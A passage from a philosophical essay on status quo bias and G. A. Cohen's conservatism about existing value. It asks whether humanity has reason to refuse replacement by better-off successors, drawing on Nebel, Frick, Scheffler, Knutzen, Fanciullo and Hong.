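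Her definition supports the early steps of the transformation. If people let their faculties decline without repair, they would end up like the victims of the virus, with human bodies but no ability to reason. A few artificial parts would prevent this and leave their bodies largely human. The later steps are the problem, because at some point people no longer have human bodies. A woman with an artificial hip clearly has a human body and a mind in a robot clearly doesn't, but it is hard to say whether someone whose brain is half artificial does.

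Finneron-Burns notices a similar difficulty in the dictionary definition. One human being is hardly humanity, but nobody can say whether two or three would be enough, just as nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap. She takes the lack of a clear answer as evidence that the definition isn't very useful. Her requirement of human bodies has the same problem. A vague boundary is tolerable, but it fits badly with her claim that intelligent life without humans is no better than extinction. If the ninth generation still counts as humanity and the tenth doesn't, her claim implies that adding one more artificial part is as bad as extinction. It is more plausible that the loss is spread over the series, as in the ten-step example. In that case, how much of what was valuable about humanity is left matters more than exactly when humanity ended.

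Evolution is another problem for the requirement. Finneron-Burns mentions that *Homo sapiens* could disappear by evolving into another species of *Homo*, probably with greater abilities, and she presumes that most people who study existential risk wouldn't find that particularly bad. If such descendants have human bodies, a creature can have one without belonging to our species. If they don't, ordinary evolution could end humanity as uploading could, but more slowly.

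Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace those that die. The comparison also helps with gradual change. If foresters plant a pine whenever an oak dies, there is always a forest on the hill, but after a few centuries the oak wood is gone, and nobody can name the day it ended. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the oaks were valuable as oaks, or only for things that pines provide equally well, such as shade.

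Continuity may explain why gradual change seems less alarming than replacement. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines human generations that each start from scratch, without knowing that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. In a gradual transformation, children still know their parents and learn their songs, even if the grandchildren sing them with artificial voices. Nina Panickssery opposes successionism but accepts gradual change. However, successors made from scratch could also learn our history, and a continuous line of generations can still lose almost everything it began with.

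People who care about the status quo may also disagree about what it is. Nebel points out that different outcomes can count as the status quo by different criteria, as when Coca-Cola replaced its drink in 1985 with New Coke, which had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers objected because they didn't want to lose the old formula, not because they disliked the new taste. A drinker might care more about keeping the brand than the flavour, or the reverse. In a gradual transformation, the families, the cities and the name "humanity" could all remain while the bodies changed. Status quo bias could make someone attached to the name and the line of descent too willing to go along, because she would see each step as keeping things as they are. It could also make someone attached to human bodies too quick to refuse, because she would see each step as a departure.

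## Conservatism about existing value

In one of G. A. Cohen's examples, a man keeps replacing defective bits of his flesh, including bits of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, until much of him is artificial. Pugh and colleagues quote Cohen's verdict that this is "surely a ghastly scenario" and his conclusion that everybody is conservative to some degree, though he didn't mean politically conservative. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about an early version of Cohen's essay, jokes that the tabloids had missed a story, "Marxist philosopher endorses conservatism without abandoning socialism".

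In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable. He holds that there is a reason to refuse a replacement even if it would be more valuable. In his words, conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". People who refuse a replacement often give a different reason, that it would turn out worse.

The reason to keep an existing valuable thing is only pro tanto. Cohen thought that justice always outweighs it and that a large enough gain in value can too, but he declined to say how much it weighs. Suppose a college's best painting scores 100 on some scale of beauty, and the reason to keep it is worth 10. The college should then refuse to destroy it for a painting that scores 105 but agree to do so for one that scores 120, while regretting the loss.

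### Two ways of valuing a thing

According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, Cohen raises three considerations. One is that we should accept some things as they come, which resembles Sandel's openness to the unbidden. The other two are ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value in it.

Particular valuing means valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material and could reuse it for an even more beautiful *Eve*, but only by destroying *David*. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David* even if we have no connection with it. Personal valuing means valuing something because of its relation to oneself. A bride may keep her wedding dress for life and turn down a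 finer one because she wasn't married in it.

Cohen bases his case for particular valuing on what it means to cherish something. A person can't decide to cherish a thing only until something better comes along, though she can sensibly decide to value it that way. If she would happily give up a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso, she values the Tintoretto only for the beauty it contains. So if valuable things deserve to be cherished, it is a mistake to care only about how much value there is.

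The argument depends mostly on that "if". Someone can cherish her grandmother's ring without thinking that every fine ring deserves the same devotion from everyone. Perhaps only things we have some connection to merit cherishing, in which case Cohen has justified only personal valuing.

A second story about Michelangelo supports the same conclusion. Suppose he makes *Eve* without harming *David* and immediately has an idea for a still better statue, which would use up *Eve*. Pugh and colleagues think the case for replacing *Eve* is much stronger than the case for replacing *David* was, because although both statues exist and are beautiful, people have admired *David* for centuries. They infer that a shared history usually gives us stronger reasons to keep a thing than its mere existence does. Cohen cannot easily say this about particular value, since he denies that such value increases with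 a thing's age.

Cohen's principle also permits considerable change. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity, but not necessarily to stay exactly the same. The college has installed plumbing and electricity without becoming a different institution. Pugh and colleagues call such changes "organic" and contrast them with a glass tower in the middle of the main quadrangle, which would break with the college's history even if it were built slowly. They admit that organic change is hard to define. The distinction matters for gradual transformation because a conservative need not object to a step that improves an existing thing, only to one that replaces it.

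### Does the reversal test apply?

Cohen claimed in a footnote that the reversal test doesn't apply to his view. He pointed to the paragraph in which Bostrom and Ord limit their question to consequences, whereas he opposes the idea that only consequences matter. He never says that the present state is a local optimum, and he can agree that the replacement would raise the total amount of value.

Pugh and colleagues find Cohen's principle "suspiciously similar to status quo bias" and his reply to the charge "not wholly persuasive". They think the worry is more serious for particular value than for personal value. That seems right, because the bride can explain her preference by pointing to her wedding, whereas someone who values *David* only as a particular thing can say little more than that it is beautiful and exists.

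In his 2015 paper, Nebel also rejects Cohen's way of avoiding the reversal test, because a principle that isn't about consequences can still affect how good they are. He imagines two drowning strangers whom you could save by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. If you count only deaths, the world where you take it seems better. But you would have acted wrongly, and Nebel thinks this can make that world worse overall. Similarly, if people are right to preserve a valuable thing, the world may be better in one respect because they preserved it. Someone who holds Cohen's principle therefore makes a claim about outcomes, and the test applies to that claim.

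Nebel thinks Cohen's principle can often meet the challenge. Suppose that a change in either direction would damage something valuable that exists now, such as a culture's way of life. Then there is a reason against both changes. It is no coincidence that this reason favours the present state, because if the present state had been different, the reason would have favoured that one. On a graph of value, this adds a narrow spike at the current position that moves when the position does.

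Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may exceed the spike. The spike is also better suited to large changes than to small ones. Raising everyone's memory by 1% would hardly destroy a way of life, so a critic can still ask why memory shouldn't improve a little. The spike helps most where one thing completely replaces another, but the reversal test was already weak in those cases.

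### How a status quo preference can be rational

Nebel's main argument has three steps:

1. If our reasons ultimately come from our desires, there is no good ground for condemning status quo bias as irrational.
2. If our reasons come instead from the things we choose between, Cohen's principle may be true. In that case, some valuable things give us a reason to keep them that would not exist if they didn't.
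3. A preference for the status quo that responds to such a reason is rational.

Economists often base rationality on desires and also call status quo bias irrational, but the two positions are hard to reconcile. A theory based on desires can't object to what a person wants, though it can require her wants to be well informed and not arbitrary. Requiring her to be well informed does little to rule out the bias, because experimenters have found it even where people seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about the status quo. The theory could demand that people ignore which option is the status quo, but that would assume the conclusion, just as it would to argue that wanting coffee is irrational by stipulating that ideal people don't drink it.

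The charge that conservatism is arbitrary sounds more promising. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on a Wednesday. His preference seems arbitrary, but someone who holds a desire-based theory has to explain why without appealing to the fact that pain is bad on any day. They might say that "on a Tuesday" is an artificial category. Nebel answers with Negative Nancy, whose greatest aim in life is to count negatively charged particles. Her aim seems just as arbitrary, even though negative charge is one of the most natural categories in physics. And "existing now" is no more artificial than "mine", which nearly everyone uses in deciding what to prefer.

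In one thought experiment, a genie offers to move British drivers to the right-hand side of the road without expense or disruption. The signs would reverse themselves, drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right, and there would be no extra accidents. Many would say that Parliament should not prefer the left just because people drive there now. Even if legislators picked a side more or less at random, that doesn't explain this judgment, because plenty of good customs began by accident, and a rule that began for a superstitious reason would be no more worth keeping. The natural explanation is that nothing about driving on the left makes it worth keeping for its own sake. A theory based on desires can't appeal to that, because on such a theory nothing is worth keeping except in relation to what people want.

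Cohen's principle can, and it also implies that Parliament has nothing to conserve. Nebel contrasts cases like this with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's children and livestock and later gives him ten children and twice as many animals. The new animals may well make up for the ones he lost, but the new children can't make up for the first ten, however delightful they are. Because the first ten existed, Job has reason to wish that they had lived, whereas nobody mourns other children he might have had but didn't.

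Nebel's conclusion is conditional on Cohen's principle, for which he offers no new argument. He uses Job's story as an analogy, on the idea that valuing a thing may be like loving someone. The story supports the principle less than it first seems to, because Job loved his children and they were wronged by being killed, whereas a statue has no right to life and may not be loved by anyone. A reader who thinks that only people, or only things we love, deserve such loyalty can agree about Job and still reject the principle.

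The argument also doesn't justify most of the preferences for the status quo found in the laboratory. People kept their mugs, their municipal bonds and their Denver quarters, and hardly any of these are worth conserving for their own sake. So Cohen's principle can't explain why people favour the status quo in general. It justifies the preference in some cases, but because the tendency also appears where there is nothing to conserve, it will sometimes be right only by luck. A rational preference for existing things would be selective. A woman who would refuse both the replacement of humanity and the genie's offer for the same reason seems to be acting out of habit, but if she would be indifferent to the genie's offer and still refuse the replacement, she may be responding to something of value.

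### Preferences that follow the status quo

Cohen's reason for preservation applies to any valuable thing that exists. A flourishing machine civilisation would have as much reason to preserve itself as humanity has, and an impartial visitor should want to preserve whichever of the two already existed.

It may seem irrational to prefer humans to machines and also machines to humans. Nebel borrows a way of describing such preferences from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who relate each preference to a reference point, here the thing that already exists. If *h* is a human civilisation and *m* a machine civilisation, the visitor's two preferences are:

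- when *h* exists, *h* ≻ₕ *m*
- when *m* exists, *m* ≻ₘ *h*

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and the small letter names the reference point. The two lines would contradict each other only if they had the same reference point. Pugh and colleagues make a similar point about statues. If Michelangelo had destroyed *David* to make *Eve*, there would now be a reason to protect *Eve* from being replaced by an even better statue, although there had earlier been a reason not to make her.

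When the roles are swapped, a person who keeps humans in one world and machines in the other has not necessarily made a mistake. She is following Cohen's principle, so her answers show status quo bias only in the neutral sense.

A critic could reply that we should distrust preferences that adapt so readily to circumstances, like those of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen has described people who come to accept and even want their own subjugation, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey blames status quo bias for such preferences. Dorsey proposes that whether one life is better for someone than another can't depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel answers that this rules out too much, because even the cost of adopting the metric system depends on which system a country already uses. He thinks a better explanation of what is wrong with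 these preferences is that domination is bad. A dominated wife therefore has reason not to want it, and Cohen's principle doesn't support keeping what is bad.

Cases involving two good things are harder. Dorsey imagines Erin, who wanted to be a great dancer, failed, and taught herself to prefer being a painter. Suppose she learns that she could succeed as a dancer after all. Nebel thinks she has some reason, though perhaps a very weak one, to stay a painter, because her idea of herself as one now exists and has value. He also warns that even if it was good for her to start preferring painting, it doesn't follow that painting is better for her. Changing a preference can spare a person years of frustration without making what she now prefers any more valuable. The same caution applies to the last generation before humanity is replaced. It might be kind to help them welcome their successors,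 but their welcome would not show that the successors were worth the loss.

A reference point may also help someone who, like Temkin, doubts that "better than" is transitive and so has no best option to choose. Nebel suggests that she could compare every option with the status quo and choose the one that improves on it most, though he isn't certain that this solves the problem. The rule works for a single choice among all the options. But if each generation in a gradual transformation applied it again from its own status quo, people could still end up completing the transformation.

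The moving reference point has another odd result. Suppose the reason to keep any existing civilisation is worth 5 units, and ten replacements are offered in turn, each 4 units better than the civilisation before it. A conservative refuses the first, since 4 is less than 5. All ten replacements together would gain 40 units and lose 50. But she would accept a single jump to the final civilisation, which gains 40 and loses only 5. She can explain this consistently, because the chain destroys ten valuable things and the jump destroys one. But if each step in the chain changed the existing civilisation instead of replacing it, there might be no loss to subtract. The result therefore depends largely on whether a step counts as change or replacement, and the line between them is vague.

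### Which things, and why?

Cohen's principle covers everything of a certain kind of value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks this is too broad and distinguishes it from two alternatives:

| Version | What we have reason to keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Existential (Cohen) | Any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake | Trading it for something better treats it as a mere means |
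| Attitudinal (Samuel Scheffler) | Valuable things that we value | Valuing a thing involves attachment to it |
| Object-affecting (Nebel) | Things worth caring about for their own sake, if it is good for them to survive | We should want things to go well for them |

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we shouldn't care about a valuable thing merely for the sake of its value, but he doubts that this rules out replacing it. He imagines someone who owns one of Princess Diana's dresses and loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses that is just as precious. The owner may value both dresses for their own sake and still have little more to regret than if she had swapped one ten-dollar note for another. So Cohen still has to explain why respecting a thing requires keeping it.

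Cohen's version would also have us preserve too much. A sandcastle can be beautiful, but nobody has reason to make it last for ever. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but someone who could have an even more pleasant one has no reason to keep the first. The principle also fails to support some things that conservatives want. If All Souls College turned itself into a Christian rock label, Cohen would surely want to change it back, but his principle gives no reason to restore the college and may even favour keeping the label, because it now exists.

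Scheffler's version avoids these problems by basing the reason to preserve existing things on our attachment to them. We grow attached to a college over years, so we aren't attached to the label that replaced it last week. We want pleasant sensations without being attached to each one. We also can't be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet, because we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with.

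But personal attachment doesn't explain every case in which preserving something seems right. Nebel doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, yet he thinks it would be wrong to let them perish if he could easily save them, even to make room for things he does value. He thinks he should save them even if the people who love them would come to love the replacement slightly more and end up slightly better off, so his reason can't just be that the loss would harm those people. There may also be beautiful planets that nobody has seen, and the attitudinal version gives no reason to protect them from someone who would make them a little prettier.

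Nebel's own version is based on what is good for the thing itself. If an existing friendship is worth caring about and lasting longer would be better for it, we have a reason to keep it going. A possible replacement gives us no matching reason because, as many philosophers think, coming into existence can't be better for something than never existing. This resembles a person-affecting view extended to things other than people. It also handles the sandcastle case, since lasting for ever may not be good for a sandcastle. Nebel admits that the idea depends on which things can fare well or badly. Most people accept that a sculptor's chisel can damage a statue, but some will deny that this is bad *for the statue*. Anyone who applies his version to the replacement offer has to decide whether things can go well or badly for humanity as such, not only for its members.

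### Is it existence that matters, or history?

Utilitarians can explain why we should keep *David* without accepting any of these versions. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who judges acts by their consequences can treat historical significance as a source of final value, meaning value that something has for its own sake. *David* then has a kind of value that a new statue lacks, so a person who keeps it is choosing the more valuable statue overall, not giving up value to preserve an existing thing.

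Two villagers' objections to replacing a forest illustrate the difference. They live beside an old oak wood, and a company offers to clear it and grow another that, by the villagers' own standards, would be more beautiful and have more birds. Anna objects that a planted wood would lack the rotting trunks and rare fungi that take centuries to develop. She thinks the new wood wouldn't really be better, so if the company could guarantee them, she would have no objection. Ben accepts that the new wood would be better in every way, but he objects to losing these particular oaks, and no guarantee about the new wood would change that.

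The villagers could find out which objection they hold by imagining a bare hill where the company could grow either wood. Anna would still choose the oaks with their fungi. Ben would choose the new wood, because no existing wood would be destroyed to make room for it.

Clara would make the same choice as Ben on the bare hill, but she wants to keep the old wood because her great-grandparents hid there during a war, and no new wood could have that past. Sass describes this kind of value. The company could tell the two apart by offering to replace a wood that sprang up last year and has no such history. Ben would still feel some reluctance, but Clara would let it go, as most people would probably let the newly carved *Eve* go.

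The replacement offer answers Anna's objection by stipulating that the new lives would be better, but it doesn't answer Clara's or Ben's. Clara can still object that the new civilisation would lack our past, and Ben can object that it would not be the one that already exists, even if it were better in every respect. Clara needn't be a conservative in Cohen's sense, because she is claiming that the outcome would be less valuable once history is included.

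*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's cases generally have this weakness, since people's judgments about them do not favour his thesis over standard views on which only the amount of value matters. The paper offers its own case, Mirrored Histories, and argues that it does favour the thesis over a wide range of such views, provided that one shares Cohen's conservative attitude. That condition seriously limits the case's use in the bias argument, because a case that persuades only people who have the attitude can't settle whether the attitude responds to a real reason or only expresses a bias. The case could still help Cohen by showing that his thesis is a distinct view, which can't easily be captured by adding to a list of valuable features. The paper also suggests that judgments that look conservative may have a different explanation.

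### Is the principle just the bias?

The essay *Against Conservatism About Value* calls Cohen's principle "a direct theoretical embodiment of status quo bias". Psychologists have shown that people favour the status quo, so we should expect them to find the principle attractive even if it is false. Many debunking arguments rely on vague stories about how a belief might have arisen, but the essay argues that this one is specific, because the bias leads people to favour exactly what the principle recommends.

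The bias and the principle do not match exactly. The bias in the experiments extends to coins and car colours, or at least to investments and road budgets, while the principle applies only to things worth keeping for their own sake. If the intuition behind the principle were nothing but the bias, one would expect people to want to keep driving on the left even if switching sides involved no expense or disruption. Yet many people who would want to keep a cathedral would not want to keep the traffic rule in that case.

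That weakens the charge but doesn't defeat it. People may be fonder of cathedrals than of traffic rules, and fondness could make the bias stronger without making it more reasonable. A critic can also accept that a bride has reason to keep her dress, since losing it would make her unhappy, but deny that anyone has reason to keep a wood that nobody knows or cares about. Cohen's principle is most distinctive in cases that ordinary explanations don't cover, and intuitions about those cases are weaker, as the newly carved *Eve* suggests.

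Even if the principle is true, status quo bias could make people exaggerate its weight. Nebel warns that they may prefer the status quo too often and use the principle as a rationalisation. They may also forget what else they are preserving. Cohen's example was ancient Egypt, which had both the pyramids and slavery. Nebel thinks injustice and harm usually matter more than keeping valuable things.

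Because Cohen did not say how much weight to give existing value, someone who wants to refuse an offer can always suppose that the weight is large enough to justify refusing. She can make this harder by choosing a weight before she knows the offer, for example by asking how much better another painting, college or forest would have to be before she would let it replace the existing one. If she would let a forest be replaced by one twice as good, but would not let humanity be replaced by successors whose lives were a hundred times as good, then she must either think that humanity has a much stronger claim to be preserved than a forest does or admit that she is refusing for some reason other than Cohen's principle.

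## Whether humanity is an existing thing worth conserving

Someone who thinks humanity has a stronger claim to be preserved than a forest has to say what she wants to preserve. It is usually clear what a painting or a college is. "Humanity" could mean the people now alive, the biological species, or human practices and traditions such as languages, sciences and ways of raising children. It could also mean human beings together with the culture they have inherited. If there is a reason to conserve existing valuable things, these answers lead to different verdicts on what may follow once everyone now alive has died naturally:

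| What we should conserve | Successors without human culture follow | Successors carry on human culture | Human beings survive but lose their culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | No objection | No objection | No objection |
| The species | Objection | Objection | No objection |
| Practices and traditions | Objection | No objection | Objection |
| Human beings with their culture | Objection | Objection | Objection |

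The replacement offer lets everyone now alive die of old age, and they would also die without it, so conserving them is no reason to refuse it. Their wish for humanity to continue is a separate reason to refuse.

Someone who wants to conserve the species has to decide how much it may change. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that such a person will naturally count future beings as human if their minds and bodies are similar to ours, and will exclude descendants who have become radically alien. Others may care mainly about whether good values govern the future, and could accept very alien descendants if they changed for the right reasons.

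If practices and traditions are what matter, whether humanity's successors could preserve them depends on which ones. Machines could carry on number theory and perhaps the string quartet. It is harder to see what they would do with midwifery or lullabies, or with funerals if none of them ever died. Biologically altered humans could keep more of these practices, so on this view they would be better successors, even if the machines were happier.

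### Humanity's final value

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value and that the appropriate response is to sustain it into the future. He contrasts this with the view that we should keep humanity going to maximise the number of happy lives. On that view, it would be just as good for trillions of people to live all at once and then die out as for them to live one generation after another over millions of years. Frick argues that people can cherish and protect a thing for its own sake without wanting more instances of it, so humanity's value can be a reason for it to last without being a reason for it to be as numerous as possible.

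In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns uses the Great Sphinx of Giza to illustrate that we can want to preserve something without wanting to create another. Unlike the Sphinx, human beings die. If each human being has final value, and cherishing them doesn't require creating more, we could cherish them all and still let humanity end. Frick told her that he doesn't intend this implication. He can avoid it by attributing the value to humanity as a lasting whole, which needs new members as a forest needs new trees.

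However, a forest can be small. If Frick's reason doesn't require a large population, ten million people with a flourishing culture might satisfy it, and successors could have most of the Earth. That is close to Shiller's suggestion that a token number of human beings would be enough. Frick's reason still counts against the replacement offer, which leaves no human beings, but it may not count against an offer nearly as drastic.

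Frick says humanity is special because of capacities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to make and appreciate art. If we should sustain these capacities, successors who had them would do just as well. But the capacities may only explain why humanity is valuable, and we should sustain humanity itself. In that case successors are no substitute, just as a more beautiful statue is no substitute for *David*. Frick's comparison of humanity with works of art fits this second interpretation, but it makes his argument depend on something like Cohen's principle. That principle would equally protect a machine civilisation once one existed.

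Mogensen doubts that humanity qualifies for protection under Cohen's principle, which covers things that are valuable on the whole. Cohen excluded unjust social arrangements, even those with some good features. Human beings are capable of profound evil and of indifference to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended", because our species had lost its worthy status. One could reply that the species also includes the victims and the people who hid them.

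Mogensen also doubts that conservatism supports preserving humanity. If species and ecosystems are valuable for their own sake, a conservative should want to keep them too, and human beings are destroying them. Mogensen cites research which found that extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians over the past 500 years are at least as high as those behind the five great mass extinctions. If humanity's successors needed no farmland and left the remaining forests alone, replacing humanity would destroy one valuable species but save thousands, so a consistent conservative might have to accept the replacement.

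Humanity's final value is also hard to combine with the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. Frick discusses this intuition, and many philosophers find it attractive. But adding a person can't be exactly as good as adding nobody. If it were, adding Tom with a good life would be exactly as good as adding him with a better one, although the better life is plainly better for Tom. So neutrality has to mean that the worlds with and without the new person are not precisely comparable. Adding Tom along with some small benefit may then also make the world neither better nor worse. Mogensen warns that new lives can "swallow up" other goods in this way. Because humanity's survival would bring billions of new lives, it might not be better than extinction overall, even if humanity has final value.

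### Attachment and unfinished business

In his Berkeley lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) starts from people's attitudes towards what happens after they die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living in this world, according to a review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book based on the lectures. He asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. In another case, everyone has become infertile, so nobody will die early but no new generation will follow. Most of us would be dismayed by either prospect, although we wouldn't lose a day of our own lives.

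According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, Scheffler thinks the best explanation of this dismay is that valuing something involves wanting it to last. The handout also describes projects that would lose their point, such as those that may not succeed until the distant future. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that our existing attachments give us powerful reasons to want human generations to continue and flourish. He believes some of our strongest reasons to care about the future come from these attachments rather than from a duty to promote the good.

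Machine successors could satisfy some of these reasons. A mathematician who hopes that someone will prove her conjecture could leave it to machines, and someone who values Bach could hope that machines will play his music. A cancer researcher would have less to hope for, since machines don't get cancer. A person who loves humanity itself would still lose what she loves.

The two scenarios can't separate these reasons, because nobody comes after us in either. A third scenario would help, one in which everyone is infertile but conscious successors will keep up our sciences and music and remember us. If most of the dismay disappeared, people would mainly have wanted someone to carry on. Any remaining dismay might come from love of human beings, or from doubt that the successors would really care about the music.

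Scheffler's emphasis on human generations suggests he would count the loss of human beings as a real loss. But people may not care only about familiar kinds of descent. Parents who raised an artificial child, taught it their language and watched it raise others might care about that line of descent as much as about an ordinary one.

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, points out that Scheffler's account mostly favours preservation. On this account, people are attached to a historically defined form of life as well as a species, and an attached person might be content if humanity never changed. Knutzen develops a different idea, that it would be a shame if humanity ended now because it is in the middle of something. For example, humanity discovered relativity and quantum mechanics only about a century ago.

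Knutzen's main example is science, which has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and can get closer to it. He assumes that art has no such goal, so although it may be good to continue making art, nobody could finish it. He calls the value of continuing something perpetuation-value, and the value of completing a worthwhile project, or getting closer to completing it, progress-value. Progress on a worthless project has no value, so the fact that humanity has started something is not in itself a reason to finish it.

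He also excludes moral goals such as justice. As long as there are people, we should make sure that nobody goes hungry, but that is no reason for there to be people. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason. He thinks discoveries like this would be meaningful even if they made nobody better off. To support this, he compares a long future with little cultural progress to a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. If average well-being is the same in both, the longer future contains more total well-being, yet the shorter one seems more meaningful.

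Successors could probably do most of this work, and machines might do it much faster. Knutzen writes about future human beings, but his reasons don't seem to require them. He compares science to a relay race many lifetimes long, in which early runners share in a victory they never see. If the successors belong to another team, our runners don't share in the win. But Knutzen also says it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about one's own contribution, because we can find the achievements important in themselves. Someone who takes that seriously has little reason to mind who finishes the work. If humanity were making slow progress in physics and the successors would finish the job, unfinished business would be a reason to *accept* the replacement offer.

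Knutzen's appeal to unfinished business would also not apply if humanity had never begun any such projects or had completed them all, since its extinction would then leave nothing undone. He accepts this because he offers unfinished business as one reason among several.

### The conflict with welfare

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to claims that humanity's future has value beyond the welfare of future lives. He argues instead that this future is exactly as good as the lives in it. His targets include Frick, Scheffler, Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that past people made sacrifices for the future of our species, and that these will be worthwhile only if future generations exist and live well.

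A numerical example illustrates his argument. Suppose humanity's future will contain 1,000 lives, each either barely worth living (+1) or barely not worth living (−1). Survival is better than extinction if all 1,000 are good, and presumably worse if all are bad. Suppose also that the lives start out evenly split, for a total of zero, and that good lives then become bad ones one at a time. After the first change, there are 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, for a total of −2. Is survival still better than extinction?

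Someone who says no seems to think that humanity's special value is less than 2 units, which makes it trivial. Someone who says yes has to say at what point the answer becomes no. If humanity's existence is worth 100 units, survival remains better until only 450 good lives are left; if it is worth 200, until only 400 are left. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such figures.

He considers whether survival and extinction might be only roughly comparable over part of this range. Neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, and one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't have made him clearly greater. But if survival is definitely worse than extinction when every life is bad, it must still become definitely worse at some first point, and choosing that point seems just as arbitrary.

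There is a good answer to the charge of triviality. Humanity's value may depend on how well people live, as Frick suggests when he says that we should want it to survive in a flourishing state and not merely to see that it "grimly soldiers on". Suppose that being human adds a fifth to a future's value if the lives in it are good on balance, and nothing otherwise. The extra value then shrinks to zero as the total value of those lives does, so survival becomes worse than extinction at the point where Fanciullo thinks it should. But the extra value is far from trivial when the alternative is replacement. If human lives are worth 100 units in total, the human future is worth 120, which is better than a future of successors whose lives are worth 115.

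The charge of arbitrariness remains, because nobody has shown that a fifth is the right proportion. But a value can have weight even if we are uncertain how much. Few people could say how much extra pay would justify moving away from their closest friends, and they don't conclude that friendship is worthless. Welfare is also harder to measure than the example suggests. It is hard to say how many pleasant evenings make up for a month of toothache, so a theory that counts only welfare also needs weights that nobody knows how to derive. Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't proved the additional values false and that the facts about their weight may be hidden from us, but he thinks our ignorance of their weight should make us suspicious of them.

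### A defence from welfare alone

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) tries to defend human survival without appealing to any value besides well-being. He imagines artificial beings called supers that use resources extremely efficiently. The resources that support one happy human could support ten supers, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Replacing the human with the supers would raise both total and average well-being. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, also favours the replacement, because ten very happy supers still add more value than one happy human. Repeating the replacement enough times would leave no humans.

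Hong's solution is to give extra weight to groups that are badly off. He motivates it with cases such as a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each, and the mall would give 1,000 people 1 unit each but wipe out the bears. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve only 500, yet many people would choose the reserve. Someone could explain this by saying that biodiversity is valuable, but Hong explains it as fairness to the bears as a group. His formula for the overall good is:

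overall good = *g*(total well-being of supers) + *g*(total well-being of humans)

The function *g* rises more and more slowly, so an extra unit of well-being counts for less when a group already has a lot. Suppose that *g* is the square root and there are 100 units of resources, each of which yields 1 unit of well-being for humans or 1,000 for supers. If humans get everything, the overall good is √100, or 10. If supers get everything, it is √100,000, or about 316.2. The best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources and produces an overall good of about 316.4. Replacing humanity entirely is therefore worse than the best division, but only by about 0.05%. If *g* is a logarithm instead, the best division gives each group half.

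The formula alone doesn't depend on whether humans already exist. On an empty planet, it would recommend creating some of each group. But it also has an absurd consequence. People could improve the world by slightly oppressing everyone who is bald, since this would split one large group into two smaller ones whose well-being counts for more. To avoid this, Hong adds that populations containing different groups are incomparable, so creating a new group never makes the world better. (He admits that forming a group through oppression then doesn't make the world worse either.)

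With this addition, Hong's theory depends on humans already existing. If only supers existed, creating humans would not make the world better, and nobody would have reason to regret their absence. The theory resembles a person-affecting view applied to groups, and it would protect an established machine civilisation just as it protects us.

The theory also offers little help to someone who refuses the replacement offer. The choice is between a future of humans and a future of successors who don't exist yet. Under the bare formula, the successors' future is far better, at 316 to 10. With Hong's addition, the two futures are incomparable. The theory supports giving humans a share once both groups exist, but it never ranks a purely human future above one that belongs entirely to the successors. Hong also treats it as fixed that sacrificing all humanity to such beings would be wrong, so a critic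 who attributes that judgment to bias will not accept a theory designed to fit it. Hong has the more modest aim of finding out what a welfare-based defence of human survival would look like.

### How much better would successors have to be?

Knutzen, Finneron-Burns, Mogensen and Hong say little about how strong the pro tanto reason to keep humanity is. Knutzen says that considerations of welfare might almost always outweigh unfinished business, and he leaves open how to trade the two off. Finneron-Burns is unsure whether any value of humanity could outweigh the suffering of its members. Mogensen suggests a limit. If human lives would contain so much suffering that a utilitarian would prefer extinction, he thinks humanity is probably not valuable enough on the whole for a conservative to keep. But that limit doesn't help with the replacement offer, where human lives may be good and the successors'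 lives better. Hong gives exact figures, but changing *g* from a square root to a logarithm raises humanity's share from 0.1% to 50%, and he doesn't say which function is correct.

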